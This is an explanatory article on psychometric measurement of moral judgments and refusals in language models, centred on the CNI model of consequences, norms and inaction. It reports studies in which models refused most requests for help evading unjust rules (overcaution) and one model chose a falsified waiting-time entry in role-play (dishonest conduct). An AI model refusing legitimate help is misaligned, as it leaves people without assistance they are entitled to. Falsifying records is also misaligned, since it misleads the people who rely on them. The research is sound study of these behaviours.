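# Measuring harm judgments and refusal in language models: psychometric methods, their validity and the internal evidence

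## What is being measured, and why one score is not enough

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by estimating which token is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then adjust it to follow instructions and decline some of them, which is called post-training. Researchers study two model behaviours that concern harm. A harm judgment is a model's stated verdict on whether an action that causes or permits harm is acceptable, or the option it chooses in a moral dilemma. A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked.

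The dilemmas come from moral psychology. In the best known, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one. A researcher can ask a model many times whether to pull the lever and publish the percentage of "yes" answers. This percentage is hard to interpret because different tendencies lead to the same answer. A model that answers "no" may be sensitive to the norm against killing, insensitive to the difference between one death and five, or reluctant to endorse any action, whatever the dilemma.

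### Four behaviours that look alike

People answer differently when asked whether an action is acceptable than when asked whether they would do it. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 participants either judged actions ("Is it acceptable to…") or said what they would do ("Would you do…") across 24 dilemmas. Closeness to the potential victim affected the choices more than the judgments. Judgments also depend on the word used to ask for them. *Moral judgment reloaded* describes an experiment in which people judged transgressions more severely when the question contained "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when it contained "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Many studies ask whether an act is "appropriate", which, as *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* points out, could mean either permissible or required.

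The same distinction applies to models. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models a scenario in which someone witnesses a crime, then asked "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" or "Do you report it?". When asked what was right, every model had a median reporting rate above 0.9. Predicted rates for people were much lower and varied with how close the witness was to the offender. The models' answers about themselves stayed near their answers about rightness, but an answer to "Do you report it?" is only a statement of intention. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) came closer to measuring conduct by placing the model inside the scenario and having it select an action. In one case Dana, a hospital administrator, can record the true average waiting time of 38 minutes or a false 29 minutes that earns the hospital a bonus. The open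 model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged the honest entry right, yet chose the false one in 20 of 32 runs when it played Dana. The two results are not perfectly comparable, because the model reasoned in writing before it judged but gave only a letter when it acted.

A choice in a dilemma also depends on the options offered. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to two-sided dilemmas. Most of the fifteen models, like the human respondents, picked the compromise most often. A forced choice between two sides therefore shows only which side a model prefers when it has no other option, and it may seldom pick that side when it has one.

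A model refuses when it declines to do what the user asked, such as writing a fraudulent email. A model that answers "No, do not pull the lever" has not refused, because it has answered the user's question by recommending inaction. The two responses are easy to confuse because both can begin with "no".

Models also refuse to answer questions in moral tests, and confusing these refusals with moral judgments has led to a mistaken finding. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini favoured the option that saves more people (the "utilitarian" answer) more often than GPT-4o, a model without a separate reasoning stage. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the study and varied the wording. Under the original question, "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time, while 69% of its replies were refusals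 or contained no clear answer. When Himmelreich described the scenario in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, the share of "yes" answers rose to 99–100%.

The first result depends on how the researcher treats the missing answers. GPT-4o endorses pulling the lever 14% of the time if they count as something other than "yes", and about 45% of the time if they are dropped. Himmelreich concludes that the non-answers are a reaction to the request for advice and not evidence of a moral stance. He considers the objection that refusal may itself reflect moral training, and replies that GPT-4o often discussed the dilemma at length after apologizing. His data support this conclusion well, but they do not establish that the 99–100% figure is the model's real view, and he grants that no wording gives privileged access to a real view.

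Some studies now record non-answers separately. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine models and obtained no valid answer, even after retries, for 13.32% of items. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest rate, at 37.81%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite the lowest, at 1.94%. These figures combine refusals, formatting failures and items that a model treats as inapplicable to an AI. Inapplicability probably explains a good part of the total, because the non-answer rate was 35.56% on one extraversion scale but below 3.4% on items about instrumental harm (harming some people to benefit others). *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) flagged 4.30% of its trials as refusals and left them unscored. For one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 118 of the 121 flagged replies engaged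 with the dilemma and declined only to place a moral question on a numeric scale.

### Two confounds in the trolley problem

Even after these behaviours are separated, a clear answer to a dilemma is still hard to interpret. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes two confounds in the trolley problem. Each is a pair of factors that always vary together, so nobody can tell which one produced the answer.

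One confound is that the dilemma forces a choice between saving the five and upholding the norm against killing. Endorsing the sacrifice can therefore reflect either more concern for the outcome or less concern for the norm. Gawronski and Ng illustrate the problem with psychopathy. People who score high on it are more willing to sacrifice one person for five. Given what else psychologists know about psychopathy, the likelier explanation is that they mind causing harm less, but a literal reading of the result would be that they care more about the general welfare.

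The other confound ties both of these to action. Saving the five requires acting, while obeying the norm requires only doing nothing. This matters because people show omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. Gawronski and Ng illustrate the problem with a reversed version of the footbridge dilemma. In the usual version, pushing a man off a bridge kills him but stops the trolley and saves the five. In the reversed version, the man is already falling into the trolley's path, where he would stop it, and a bystander could save him by grabbing his arm. Obeying the norm now requires acting, and saving the five requires doing nothing. Three imaginary respondents, each with a single tendency, would answer as follows.

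| Respondent | Push the man? | Grab his arm? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only to save the most lives | Yes | No |
| Follows only norms against killing and for rescue | No | Yes |
| Always prefers inaction | No | No |

The usual footbridge dilemma cannot distinguish a respondent who follows norms from one who prefers inaction, however many times it is asked, but the two versions together can. The problem of psychopathy remains, because a strong concern for outcomes and a weak concern for norms both favour pushing. To tell these apart, a researcher has to vary the outcomes as well, for instance by making the sacrifice prevent stomach cramps instead of deaths. A respondent who cares about outcomes then has no reason to endorse the sacrifice.

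The share of "yes" answers to one dilemma is a single number, which is not enough to estimate the separate influences of consequences, norms and inaction, because these are three unknowns. The CNI model, named after these factors, estimates them from answers to four versions of each dilemma.

A "yes" to pulling the lever is no easier to interpret than a "no". *CAN Algorithm* gives three possible reasons for it: weak sensitivity to norms, strong sensitivity to consequences, and a general preference for action. The problem extends beyond trolley cases, because the utilitarian option is the active one in nearly all the sacrificial dilemmas in the literature, according to *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*. Researchers nonetheless commonly label "do something" as utilitarian and "do nothing" as deontological (based on duties or rules). *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*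 criticises this practice for building a contested theory of moral judgment into the scoring.

### The same defect in refusal tests

An ordinary refusal test presents a model with harmful requests and counts how many it declines. Declining follows the norm against assisting with harm, is the inactive response, and usually has better consequences. Because all three factors favour the same answer, the test separates them less well than the trolley problem, where consequences oppose the other two. A 95% refusal rate could come from a model that weighs the harm, one that matches requests against forbidden categories, or one that declines anything unusual.

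If a model also refuses many harmless requests (over-refusal), its high score on harmful ones reflects a general reluctance to answer. Signal detection theory summarizes the results on both kinds of request in two numbers, one for how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests and one for how readily the model refuses overall. Neither number shows whether the model responds to a rule or to the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

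In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) come closest to testing that. They wrote requests for help evading rules that do not deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates by family status or a workplace rule that an employer changed retroactively. They excluded cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule or where the method of evasion gave a model a separate reason to refuse. Across 18 model configurations, models declined 75.4% of the requests. According to the language model that graded the responses, the models engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases. Pattison and colleagues infer that refusal is decoupled from the capacity to reason about whether a rule is legitimate.

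The result is good evidence that recognising a bad rule often doesn't change a model's response. It is weaker evidence that the models are deferring to rules, because helping always meant both acting and breaking a rule. A general reluctance to help with anything contentious would produce similar figures. A counterpart to the reversed footbridge would be a request that the assistant breaks a norm by declining, such as a plea for first-aid instructions after an overdose.

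### What psychometrics asks of a test

Psychometrics measures properties that nobody can observe directly, such as conscientiousness or reasoning ability. It calls these properties latent and treats answers to test questions, or items, as signs of them. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with ordinary AI benchmarking, which compiles many tasks, averages the scores and ranks the models. A benchmark can be useful even if nobody has defined the property its scores reflect, but a claim that one model is "more sensitive to norms" than another requires a definition of that sensitivity and evidence that the items measure it. Ye and colleagues use "psychological construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, and they make no claim about mental states.

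Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when a researcher repeats it or substitutes equivalent items. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is named after. A test can be reliable without having construct validity, and Himmelreich's data contain an unusually clear example. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to the lever question in 88–100% of runs under every wording in his main comparison. It also answered "yes" when he reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so the consistency came from a bias toward the word "yes" rather than a firm moral view.

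A test can also be invalid because its score is mislabelled. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that what psychologists classify as utilitarian judgment lacks essential features of a utilitarian outlook, and that ordinary moral notions explain it better. On that view, even perfectly consistent answers to the trolley problem would not measure utilitarianism. One way to check a label is to test discriminant validity, which *AI Psychometrics* (2026) describes as weak correlation between a construct and others unrelated to it. Another is to compare the score with behaviour outside the test, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) did for tests of sexism, racism and morality, using realistic tasks.

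### A language model as a respondent

A researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times, because a model that receives each question in a new session doesn't remember its earlier answers as a person would. Himmelreich collected 1,000 answers per model and dilemma for his replication, enough to estimate a percentage to within about three points. That estimate applies only to one wording at one time. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, with the same prompt and the same model version. Himmelreich suspects a change in the software OpenAI uses to serve the model.

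How much a model's answers vary between repetitions depends partly on the sampling temperature. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours the likelier ones. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 60% and "yes" 40%. At temperature 1, about 600 of 1,000 answers will be "no", and at 0.2, about 880 will be. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, all 1,000 will be "no". An experimenter could therefore produce perfect agreement between repetitions by changing one parameter, so such agreement is little evidence of how much more probable "no" was than "yes".

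Wording is the larger difficulty. In a human study, the questionnaire is separate from the respondent. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, observe that when a researcher instructs a model to answer as a particular person, the prompt is the instrument and also defines the respondent. They gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models and varied the instructions, the wording and the symbols for the answer options without changing the meaning. Equivalent prompts typically shifted the distribution of answers by half a step to a full step on a five-point scale. For a substantial share of items, these changes explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to leading commercial systems, although GPT-4o's answers about the lever show that wording can affect larger models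 too. Himmelreich leaves open the possibility that a model has no stable disposition behind such answers and constructs each one from its context.

Researchers can record a language model's internal processing, which gives them evidence that a questionnaire cannot. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms a long list of numbers for every token. Anyone with access to the model's weights can record these numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can use steering, which means adding a vector to the activations during processing and observing whether the model's behaviour changes. Pattison and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhao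 and others that found separate internal representations for the harmfulness of a request and for refusal. If this separation is general, a refusal rate combines two quantities that are distinct inside the model.

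## Formal models that separate consequences, norms and inaction

### Process dissociation

The simplest way to separate two tendencies that conflict in one dilemma is to add a second dilemma in which they agree. Psychologists call this process dissociation and first used it in memory research. Conway and Gawronski (2013) were the first to apply it to moral dilemmas, in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, according to *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*. Each of their dilemmas has two versions. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes an example in which townspeople are hiding from soldiers and a baby is about to cry. In the incongruent version, the soldiers will murder everyone if they hear the baby, so smothering it breaks a norm but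 saves more lives. In the congruent version, the soldiers would only force the townspeople to do hard labour, so the norm and the consequences both count against killing the baby.

The model has two parameters. U is the probability that an answer follows the consequences, which means accepting the harm in the incongruent version and rejecting it in the congruent one. When the answer does not follow the consequences, D is the probability that the respondent rejects the harm in both versions. Otherwise the respondent accepts the harm in both. This gives two equations:

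- P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U)D
- P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U)D

U is the rejection rate in congruent dilemmas minus the rejection rate in incongruent dilemmas, and D is the incongruent rejection rate divided by 1 − U. Participants in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition* accepted the harm in 23.9% of congruent and 56.8% of incongruent dilemmas, so they rejected it in 76.1% and 43.2%. Treating the sample as a single respondent gives U = 0.761 − 0.432 = 0.33 and D = 0.432 / 0.671 = 0.64.

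With separate U and D scores, researchers can answer questions that a single percentage can't, such as why people with psychopathic traits favour sacrificing one person to save five. Conway, in *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, attributes this preference to a lower D, with no increase in U.

D is undefined for a respondent whose answers are all utilitarian, because U is then 1 and dividing by 1 − U gives zero divided by zero. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had to exclude five participants for this reason from the two experiments in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, which used 10 incongruent and 10 congruent dilemmas to test whether conversations with a language model shift people's moral inclinations.

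A more serious problem is that a norm forbids the proposed action in every dilemma in the battery, as in the trolley problem. Always following the norm and never acting both give D = 1, so D still does not separate norms from inaction.

### Four versions of each dilemma

*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) separates norms from inaction by adding dilemmas in which a norm prescribes the action. The researchers started from pairs such as killing a person and letting the same person die, which have the same immediate outcome. One norm forbids killing, and another prescribes saving a person who would otherwise die. They then added wider consequences that made each action's benefits either larger or smaller than its harms, and wrote realistic scenarios around them.

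In the immune-deficiency dilemma, the respondent directs a hospital in a developing country where a foreign student volunteer has caught a contagious virus. The last column of the table below shows the share of the 201 participants in one of the 2017 experiments who chose to act, from figures the research group published in 2020.

| Version | Norm | Benefits of acting | Situation | Chose to act |
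|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | Forbids the action | Exceed costs | The virus kills children and old people. A drug would stop it spreading but would kill the student, who would otherwise survive. Give it to her? | 28.9% |
| p2 | Forbids the action | Fall short of costs | The same, except that the virus causes only severe stomach cramps. | 24.4% |
| p3 | Prescribes the action | Exceed costs | The student will die unless she goes home for treatment. Moving her risks spreading a virus that gives other people cramps. Send her home? | 52.2% |
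| p4 | Prescribes the action | Fall short of costs | The same, except that the virus kills children and old people. | 40.3% |

Versions p1 and p4 are incongruent because the norm and the consequences favour opposite options. Versions p2 and p3 are congruent. Process dissociation uses only p1 and p2.

The original battery has six scenarios, each in four versions, for a total of 24 dilemmas. The scenarios draw on public controversies, including the return of an American doctor with Ebola in 2014 and the assisted suicide of a patient with brain cancer. Each person gives only six answers to each version, so individual rates can change only in steps of 17 percentage points. Researchers therefore use the 24 dilemmas to compare groups. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of such measures, describes a larger battery for research on individuals, with twelve scenarios and 48 dilemmas. Gawronski and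 Ng count only 44 of these as usable, because one of the original scenarios, about an abduction, did not produce the intended response to norms.

### The tree and its equations

The CNI model is a multinomial processing tree, a statistical model that explains response frequencies by a branching sequence of unobserved processes, each with a probability. The respondent decides by the consequences with probability C, acting if the benefits outweigh the harms and doing nothing if the harms outweigh the benefits. If the consequences do not decide the answer, the respondent follows the norm with probability N. If neither decides it, the respondent chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I, regardless of the dilemma's content.

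All three parameters range from 0 to 1. A value of 0 for C or N means no sensitivity, but the neutral value of I is 0.5. Values of I above 0.5 show a preference for inaction, and values below 0.5 show a preference for action.

The probability of reaching the last branch and then acting is g = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). Adding up the paths that lead to action in each version gives four equations:

- p1 (forbidden, benefits exceed costs) = C + g
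- p2 (forbidden, benefits fall short) = g
- p3 (prescribed, benefits exceed costs) = C + (1 − C)N + g
- p4 (prescribed, benefits fall short) = (1 − C)N + g

In p2, for instance, the consequences and the norm both favour inaction, so the only path to action is g. In p3, both favour action, so every path leads to action except the one that ends in a general preference for inaction.

Applied to p1 and p2 alone, these equations show that process dissociation measures U = C and D = N + (1 − N)I, so a change in D may come from norms, inaction or both. In one of the 2017 experiments, the question wording affected both. *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) reports N = 0.32 and I = 0.44 for participants who judged whether actions were acceptable, and N = 0.23 and I = 0.58 for those who said whether they would perform them. With these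 values, D rises from 0.62 to 0.68, which looks like a stronger commitment to norms even though N fell. Gawronski and Ng expect such opposite shifts to cancel out in D, but here the rise in I outweighs the fall in N.

### The constraint and what it tests

The equations contain three unknowns and predict four rates, which leaves one prediction that the data can contradict. Since p1 − p2 = C and p3 − p4 = C, it follows that

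p1 − p2 = p3 − p4.

Changing the consequences must therefore shift the rate of action by the same number of percentage points whether the norm forbids the action or prescribes it. If the rates satisfy this constraint exactly, the parameters follow directly:

- C = p1 − p2
- N = (p4 − p2) / (1 − C)
- I = (1 − p3) / (1 − p3 + p2)

The formula for I uses only the congruent dilemmas, and only the answers that go against both the norm and the consequences. These answers are acting in p2 and failing to act in p3, and I is the share that are failures to act. Such answers are usually a minority, so I is estimated from less data than C or N. In four studies that used the 48 dilemmas, Gawronski and colleagues compared scores from odd- and even-numbered trials and obtained reliability coefficients of 0.65 for C and 0.67 for N, but only 0.35 for I.

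### Fitting the model to data

Observed rates rarely satisfy the constraint exactly, so researchers estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood. For any candidate values of C, N and I, the equations give four probabilities of action, from which a program calculates the probability of the observed counts. The program then searches for the values that make that probability highest.

The usual test of fit is the statistic G², which measures how far the observed counts depart from the fitted ones. For each version, the researcher counts the "act" and "do not act" answers and multiplies each count by the logarithm of its ratio to the fitted count. G² is twice the sum of the eight results. If the constraint is true, G² exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of samples. To compare two groups on one parameter, the researcher refits the model with that parameter set equal in both and checks how much G² increases.

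Suppose a respondent answers 100 dilemmas of each version and chooses to act in 32, 9, 68 and 52 of them. The effect of consequences is 32 − 9 = 23 points when the norm forbids the action and 68 − 52 = 16 points when it prescribes it. The best-fitting probabilities are about 0.30, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.50, which make both differences 0.20. The estimates follow from the formulas above:

- C = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20
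- N = (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.50
- I = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75

G² is 0.64, so the gap between 23 and 16 points could easily be due to chance. If the respondent had answered 1,000 dilemmas of each version with the same percentages, the estimates would be the same, but G² would be 6.4 and the test would reject the model. The result depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the misfit, which matters for language models because researchers can collect thousands of answers cheaply.

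A parameter that differs reliably from zero may still be small. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction* reports a good fit (G² = 0.95), with C = 0.12, N = 0.25 and I = 0.45. It describes the participants as highly sensitive to both consequences and norms because C and N were significantly above zero. But a C of 0.12 means that reversing the balance of costs and benefits changed the rate of action by only 12 percentage points.

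The model usually fits the data. Gawronski and colleagues list 23 published studies of their own that used the original battery, and the data departed significantly from the model in two. But these tests pool the answers to all the scenarios, and the group's item-level figures show that the constraint can fail within a scenario. In one of the 2017 experiments, consequences shifted the rate of action in the immune-deficiency dilemma above by 4.5 points when the norm forbade the action and by 11.9 when it prescribed it. In a dilemma about torture, the shifts were 49.3 points when the norm forbade the action and 23.9 when it prescribed it. Each dilemma showed the same direction of difference in all eight of the 2017 experiments. When the six scenarios of that one experiment are averaged, the two shifts are 21.8 and 18.7 points, and the model fits. A good fit to pooled data therefore does not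 show that the model describes the answers to any particular dilemma, and a study that tests a language model on two or three scenarios cannot rely on this averaging.

### What the fit test cannot detect

C comes first in the tree, but the order only determines which probability is conditional on which. It does not imply that people consider consequences before norms. Gawronski and colleagues acknowledge that the order of C and N is arbitrary, because all six orders of the parameters fit any data set equally well. They put I last so that it can range from a preference for action to a preference for inaction.

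The order changes the estimates. The table below scores the fitted rates from the invented example (0.30, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.50) in four ways. The parallel tree, from *CAN Algorithm*, first estimates the probability that either norms or consequences drive an answer, here 0.60, and then divides those answers according to which of the two is stronger. In the CAN algorithm, which uses no tree, C is the average change in the rate of action when benefits exceed costs, N is the average change when a norm prescribes the action, and A is the overall rate of action.

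| Scoring method | Consequences | Norms | General preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNI model, C first | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 for inaction |
| Same model, N first | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.75 for inaction |
| Parallel tree | 0.33 of principled answers | 0.67 of principled answers | 0.25 for action |
| CAN algorithm | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 for action |

The order of C and N in the tree can even reverse which sensitivity looks stronger. For one group in the 2017 experiments, N was 0.25 and C was 0.21 with C first, but N was 0.20 and C was 0.26 with N first. A claim that a respondent is "more sensitive to norms than to consequences" may therefore reflect only the order used. Comparisons between groups depend less on this order. When Gawronski and colleagues reversed C and N in 24 such comparisons, every difference kept its direction, and three changed between significant and non-significant.

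The model also assumes that forbidding and prescribing norms have equal strength, and the fit test cannot check this assumption. Suppose a respondent has C = 0.2 and no general preference (I = 0.5), but follows forbidding norms with probability 0.6 and prescribing norms with probability 0.4. The four rates are 0.36, 0.16, 0.76 and 0.56. Both differences are 0.20, so the fit is perfect, but the estimates are N = 0.5 and I = 0.6. The respondent appears to prefer inaction, but actually follows rules against doing harm more often than rules to prevent it.

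Gawronski and Ng reply that the model allows for unequal norms because the difference between N and I captures the asymmetry. They acknowledge as a known limitation that a stronger effect of forbidding norms would violate the assumption that N is the same in every version, and could distort the estimates. A high I therefore does not by itself show a general reluctance to act, and psychologists still dispute what the parameters mean.

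### Respondents that never vary

If a language model uses greedy decoding and treats every scenario alike, all four rates are 0 or 1, and some of the parameters may be undefined. The table shows what the equations give for five such respondents.

| Respondent | p1, p2, p3, p4 | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always acts | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the norm | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | Undefined |
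| Always follows the consequences | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Acts only if both favour it | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 (model does not fit) |

If the respondent always follows the norm, no answer reaches the last branch of the tree, so the data cannot determine I, and any value of I predicts the same four rates. If the respondent always follows the consequences, no answer reaches the second branch either, so both N and I are undefined. I is also undefined for a respondent that follows the norm in half the scenarios and the consequences in the other half, because it never goes against both the norm and the consequences. According to Gawronski and Ng, the estimation cannot converge on a solution for purely norm-following or purely outcome-following answers, and I is unreliable for a mixture of the two. Any value a program prints for I in these cases is arbitrary, so even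 0.5 does not mean "no preference".

Nearly consistent respondents are almost as difficult. Suppose a model follows the norm in 47 of the 48 dilemmas but acts in the other one, where the norm and the consequences both oppose acting. The estimate of I is then 0, the strongest possible preference for action. If the model had instead failed to act where both favoured acting, the estimate would have been 1. Because a single answer determines the estimate, a study of such a model should report how many answers went against both the norm and the consequences.

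The last respondent in the table shows a different kind of failure. It acts only when the norm and the consequences both favour acting, as a cautious language model plausibly might. This rule breaks the constraint, because consequences fully determine the answer when the norm prescribes the action but have no effect when the norm forbids it. From the best-fitting estimates, the respondent appears partly sensitive to consequences, partly sensitive to norms and otherwise inactive. With twelve answers per version, G² is about 29, so the test clearly rejects the model, but a reader who saw only the three estimates would not know this. The CNI model can reproduce only the first four patterns in the table, out of sixteen possible patterns of fixed answers to the four versions.

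The CAN algorithm avoids undefined values because it only averages and subtracts rates. It gives the norm-following respondent C = 0, N = 1 and A = 0.5, and the outcome-following respondent C = 1, N = 0 and A = 0.5. The respondent that acts only when consequences and norms both favor action gets C = 0.5 and N = 0.5. Because the algorithm has no test of fit, the output does not show that the two influences depend on each other in this case. The scores are also often correlated, and Gawronski and Ng advise controlling for the other two when testing an effect on one.

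Repeating the questions under greedy decoding adds no information, because the model gives the same answer each time. A thousand runs of the 24 dilemmas produce 24 answers, each copied a thousand times, and a researcher who treats them as 24,000 independent observations will get a greatly inflated G² and confidence intervals that are far too narrow. Any rate between 0 and 1 reflects differences between scenarios. A C of 0.5 could mean that consequences settled the answer in half of the scenarios, a result that depends on the choice of scenarios as much as on the model. To estimate how likely the model is to follow the consequences in a single scenario, the researcher has to sample its answers at a temperature above zero or read the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no".

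## What studies of people show about the validity of the parameters

The CNI equations turn any set of answers, even random ones, into three numbers. Psychologists wrote the dilemmas for people and have mainly used people to test whether the numbers measure what their names suggest.

### Reliability

Gawronski and Ng report a study in which American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered the dilemmas twice, one month apart. The table below includes Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how closely answers agree across items meant to reflect the same property. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.7.

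| Parameter | Correlation after one month | Alpha, first session | Alpha, second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (consequences) | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| N (norms) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| I (inaction) | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

C and N are reliable enough to compare individuals, but I is not. Either people's preference for inaction changes from month to month, or the dilemmas measure it badly, and the alphas suggest bad measurement. Random error limits the correlation between two measurements to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For I this limit is √(0.53 × 0.37) = 0.44, barely above the observed 0.41, so the result is about what one would expect if nobody's preference had changed. The calculation is only approximate, since the correlation for C (0.81) exceeds its own limit (0.71), probably because people hold stable views about particular dilemmas, which alpha does not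 count as reliability.

Low reliability also makes correlations look weaker than they are. If the preference for inaction (I) truly correlated at 0.5 with a perfectly measured trait, a researcher using scores with a reliability of 0.37 would expect to observe a correlation of only 0.30. A study of individuals that finds no relationship with I is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Comparisons between groups are less affected, because much of the error averages out.

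Gawronski and colleagues also checked whether the parameters predict answers to other dilemmas. They estimated all three from half of each person's trials, then used them to predict answers to the dilemmas in the other half that were built like the trolley problem. N significantly predicted answers in all eight analyses, C in seven and I in four. Together the parameters explained 16% to 27% of the variation in answers.

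### Selective influence

One way to check a parameter's construct validity is to test for selective influence. A manipulation aimed at the process the parameter is meant to measure should change that parameter but not the others.

According to Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, weighing costs and benefits takes effort, while the reaction against causing harm is automatic. Adding cognitive load by occupying people's memory should therefore lower C. Two of the 2017 experiments, with 194 participants each, tested this by having people answer the dilemmas while doing either an easy or a demanding memorization task.

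Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, varied what people thought about instead. They told some participants to follow their gut reactions and others to think about reasons that would justify their answers. The three experiments had 165, 249 and 503 participants.

Two more of the 2017 experiments, with 184 and 198 participants, compared people with low and high psychopathy scores, because researchers cannot assign people to be psychopathic. The table shows all seven comparisons, with an asterisk marking statistically significant differences.

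| Comparison | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to high load, experiment 1 | 0.21 to 0.18 | 0.25 to 0.25 | 0.47 to 0.52* |
| Low to high load, experiment 2 | 0.21 to 0.17 | 0.28 to 0.27 | 0.46 to 0.55* |
| Gut reactions to reasons, experiment 1 | 0.20 to 0.19 | 0.40 to 0.49* | 0.48 to 0.44 |
| Gut reactions to reasons, experiment 2 | 0.29 to 0.32* | 0.56 to 0.62* | 0.53 to 0.59* |
| Gut reactions to reasons, experiment 3 | 0.27 to 0.25 | 0.61 to 0.67* | 0.55 to 0.59 |
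| Low to high psychopathy, experiment 1 | 0.25 to 0.20 | 0.25 to 0.12* | 0.57 to 0.53 |
| Low to high psychopathy, experiment 2 | 0.27 to 0.13* | 0.36 to 0.00* | 0.59 to 0.53* |

Cognitive load twice changed only I. This is good evidence that I is more than noise and can change separately from N. But the theory predicted a change in C, so either the theory is wrong or the parameters do not correspond to the processes it describes. Gawronski and colleagues conclude that load makes people less willing to act, not worse at weighing outcomes. Other results on mental effort are inconsistent. According to Ng and colleagues, time pressure lowered only C in one study, but telling people to deliberate had no significant effect on C in a follow-up.

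Thinking about reasons raised N in all three experiments. The third also had a group who thought about their intuitions, and their N was only 0.59, which suggests that what people thought about mattered more than whether they stopped to think. Only N changed in the first and third experiments, but C and I also rose in the second. In the first two experiments, the share of people endorsing action in trolley-like dilemmas barely changed, so a study that recorded only that share would have missed the effect on N.

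The psychopathy results fit what psychologists expected about norms. They also suggest that psychopathic people's more "utilitarian" answers do not come from greater concern for consequences, because in the second experiment these people were less sensitive to consequences as well. However, someone who answered at random would have C = 0, N = 0 and I = 0.5, and the high-psychopathy group in that experiment was not far from this. Gawronski and colleagues generally use attention checks to exclude people who did not read the dilemmas. They also cite a later study by Luke and Gawronski that traced some of the differences to a poor understanding of society's standards and others to indifference toward standards that the participants did understand, a pattern that inattention alone would not easily explain.

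### Disagreement about the norms

*Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) is the most sustained criticism of the model. It objects first to treating inaction as separate from deontology. The rule "first, do no harm" forbids harmful actions even when they would prevent greater harm, so a person who follows it will often prefer inaction. Gawronski and colleagues largely agree, and accept that the I parameter may reflect either an aversion to causing harm or a response bias unrelated to morality, and that the model does not separate the two. They keep N and I as separate parameters because the two lead to different answers when a norm prescribes action. N therefore measures only how much answers change between forbidden and prescribed actions, and a high I does not mean that a person is ignoring norms.

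Baron and Goodwin also doubt that participants see the norms the researchers intended. In the transplant dilemma, a surgeon can take organs from a comatose patient to help five others. In the versions where a norm prescribes action, a colleague is about to take the organs and the surgeon can report him. Baron and Goodwin argue that the duty to stop a colleague is much weaker than the prohibition on killing. Interfering also has drawbacks, such as undermining authority, and the colleague may know something the surgeon does not. When Baron and Goodwin asked people which option a rule favoured in some of the dilemmas, many gave a different answer from the one the researchers had assumed.

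Gawronski and colleagues reply that people can act in line with a norm without consciously identifying it. They take N to describe a pattern of behaviour, which requires only that people answer as if they shared the researchers' classification. As evidence, they point out that the model usually fits and that N was above zero in every sample except one high-psychopathy group.

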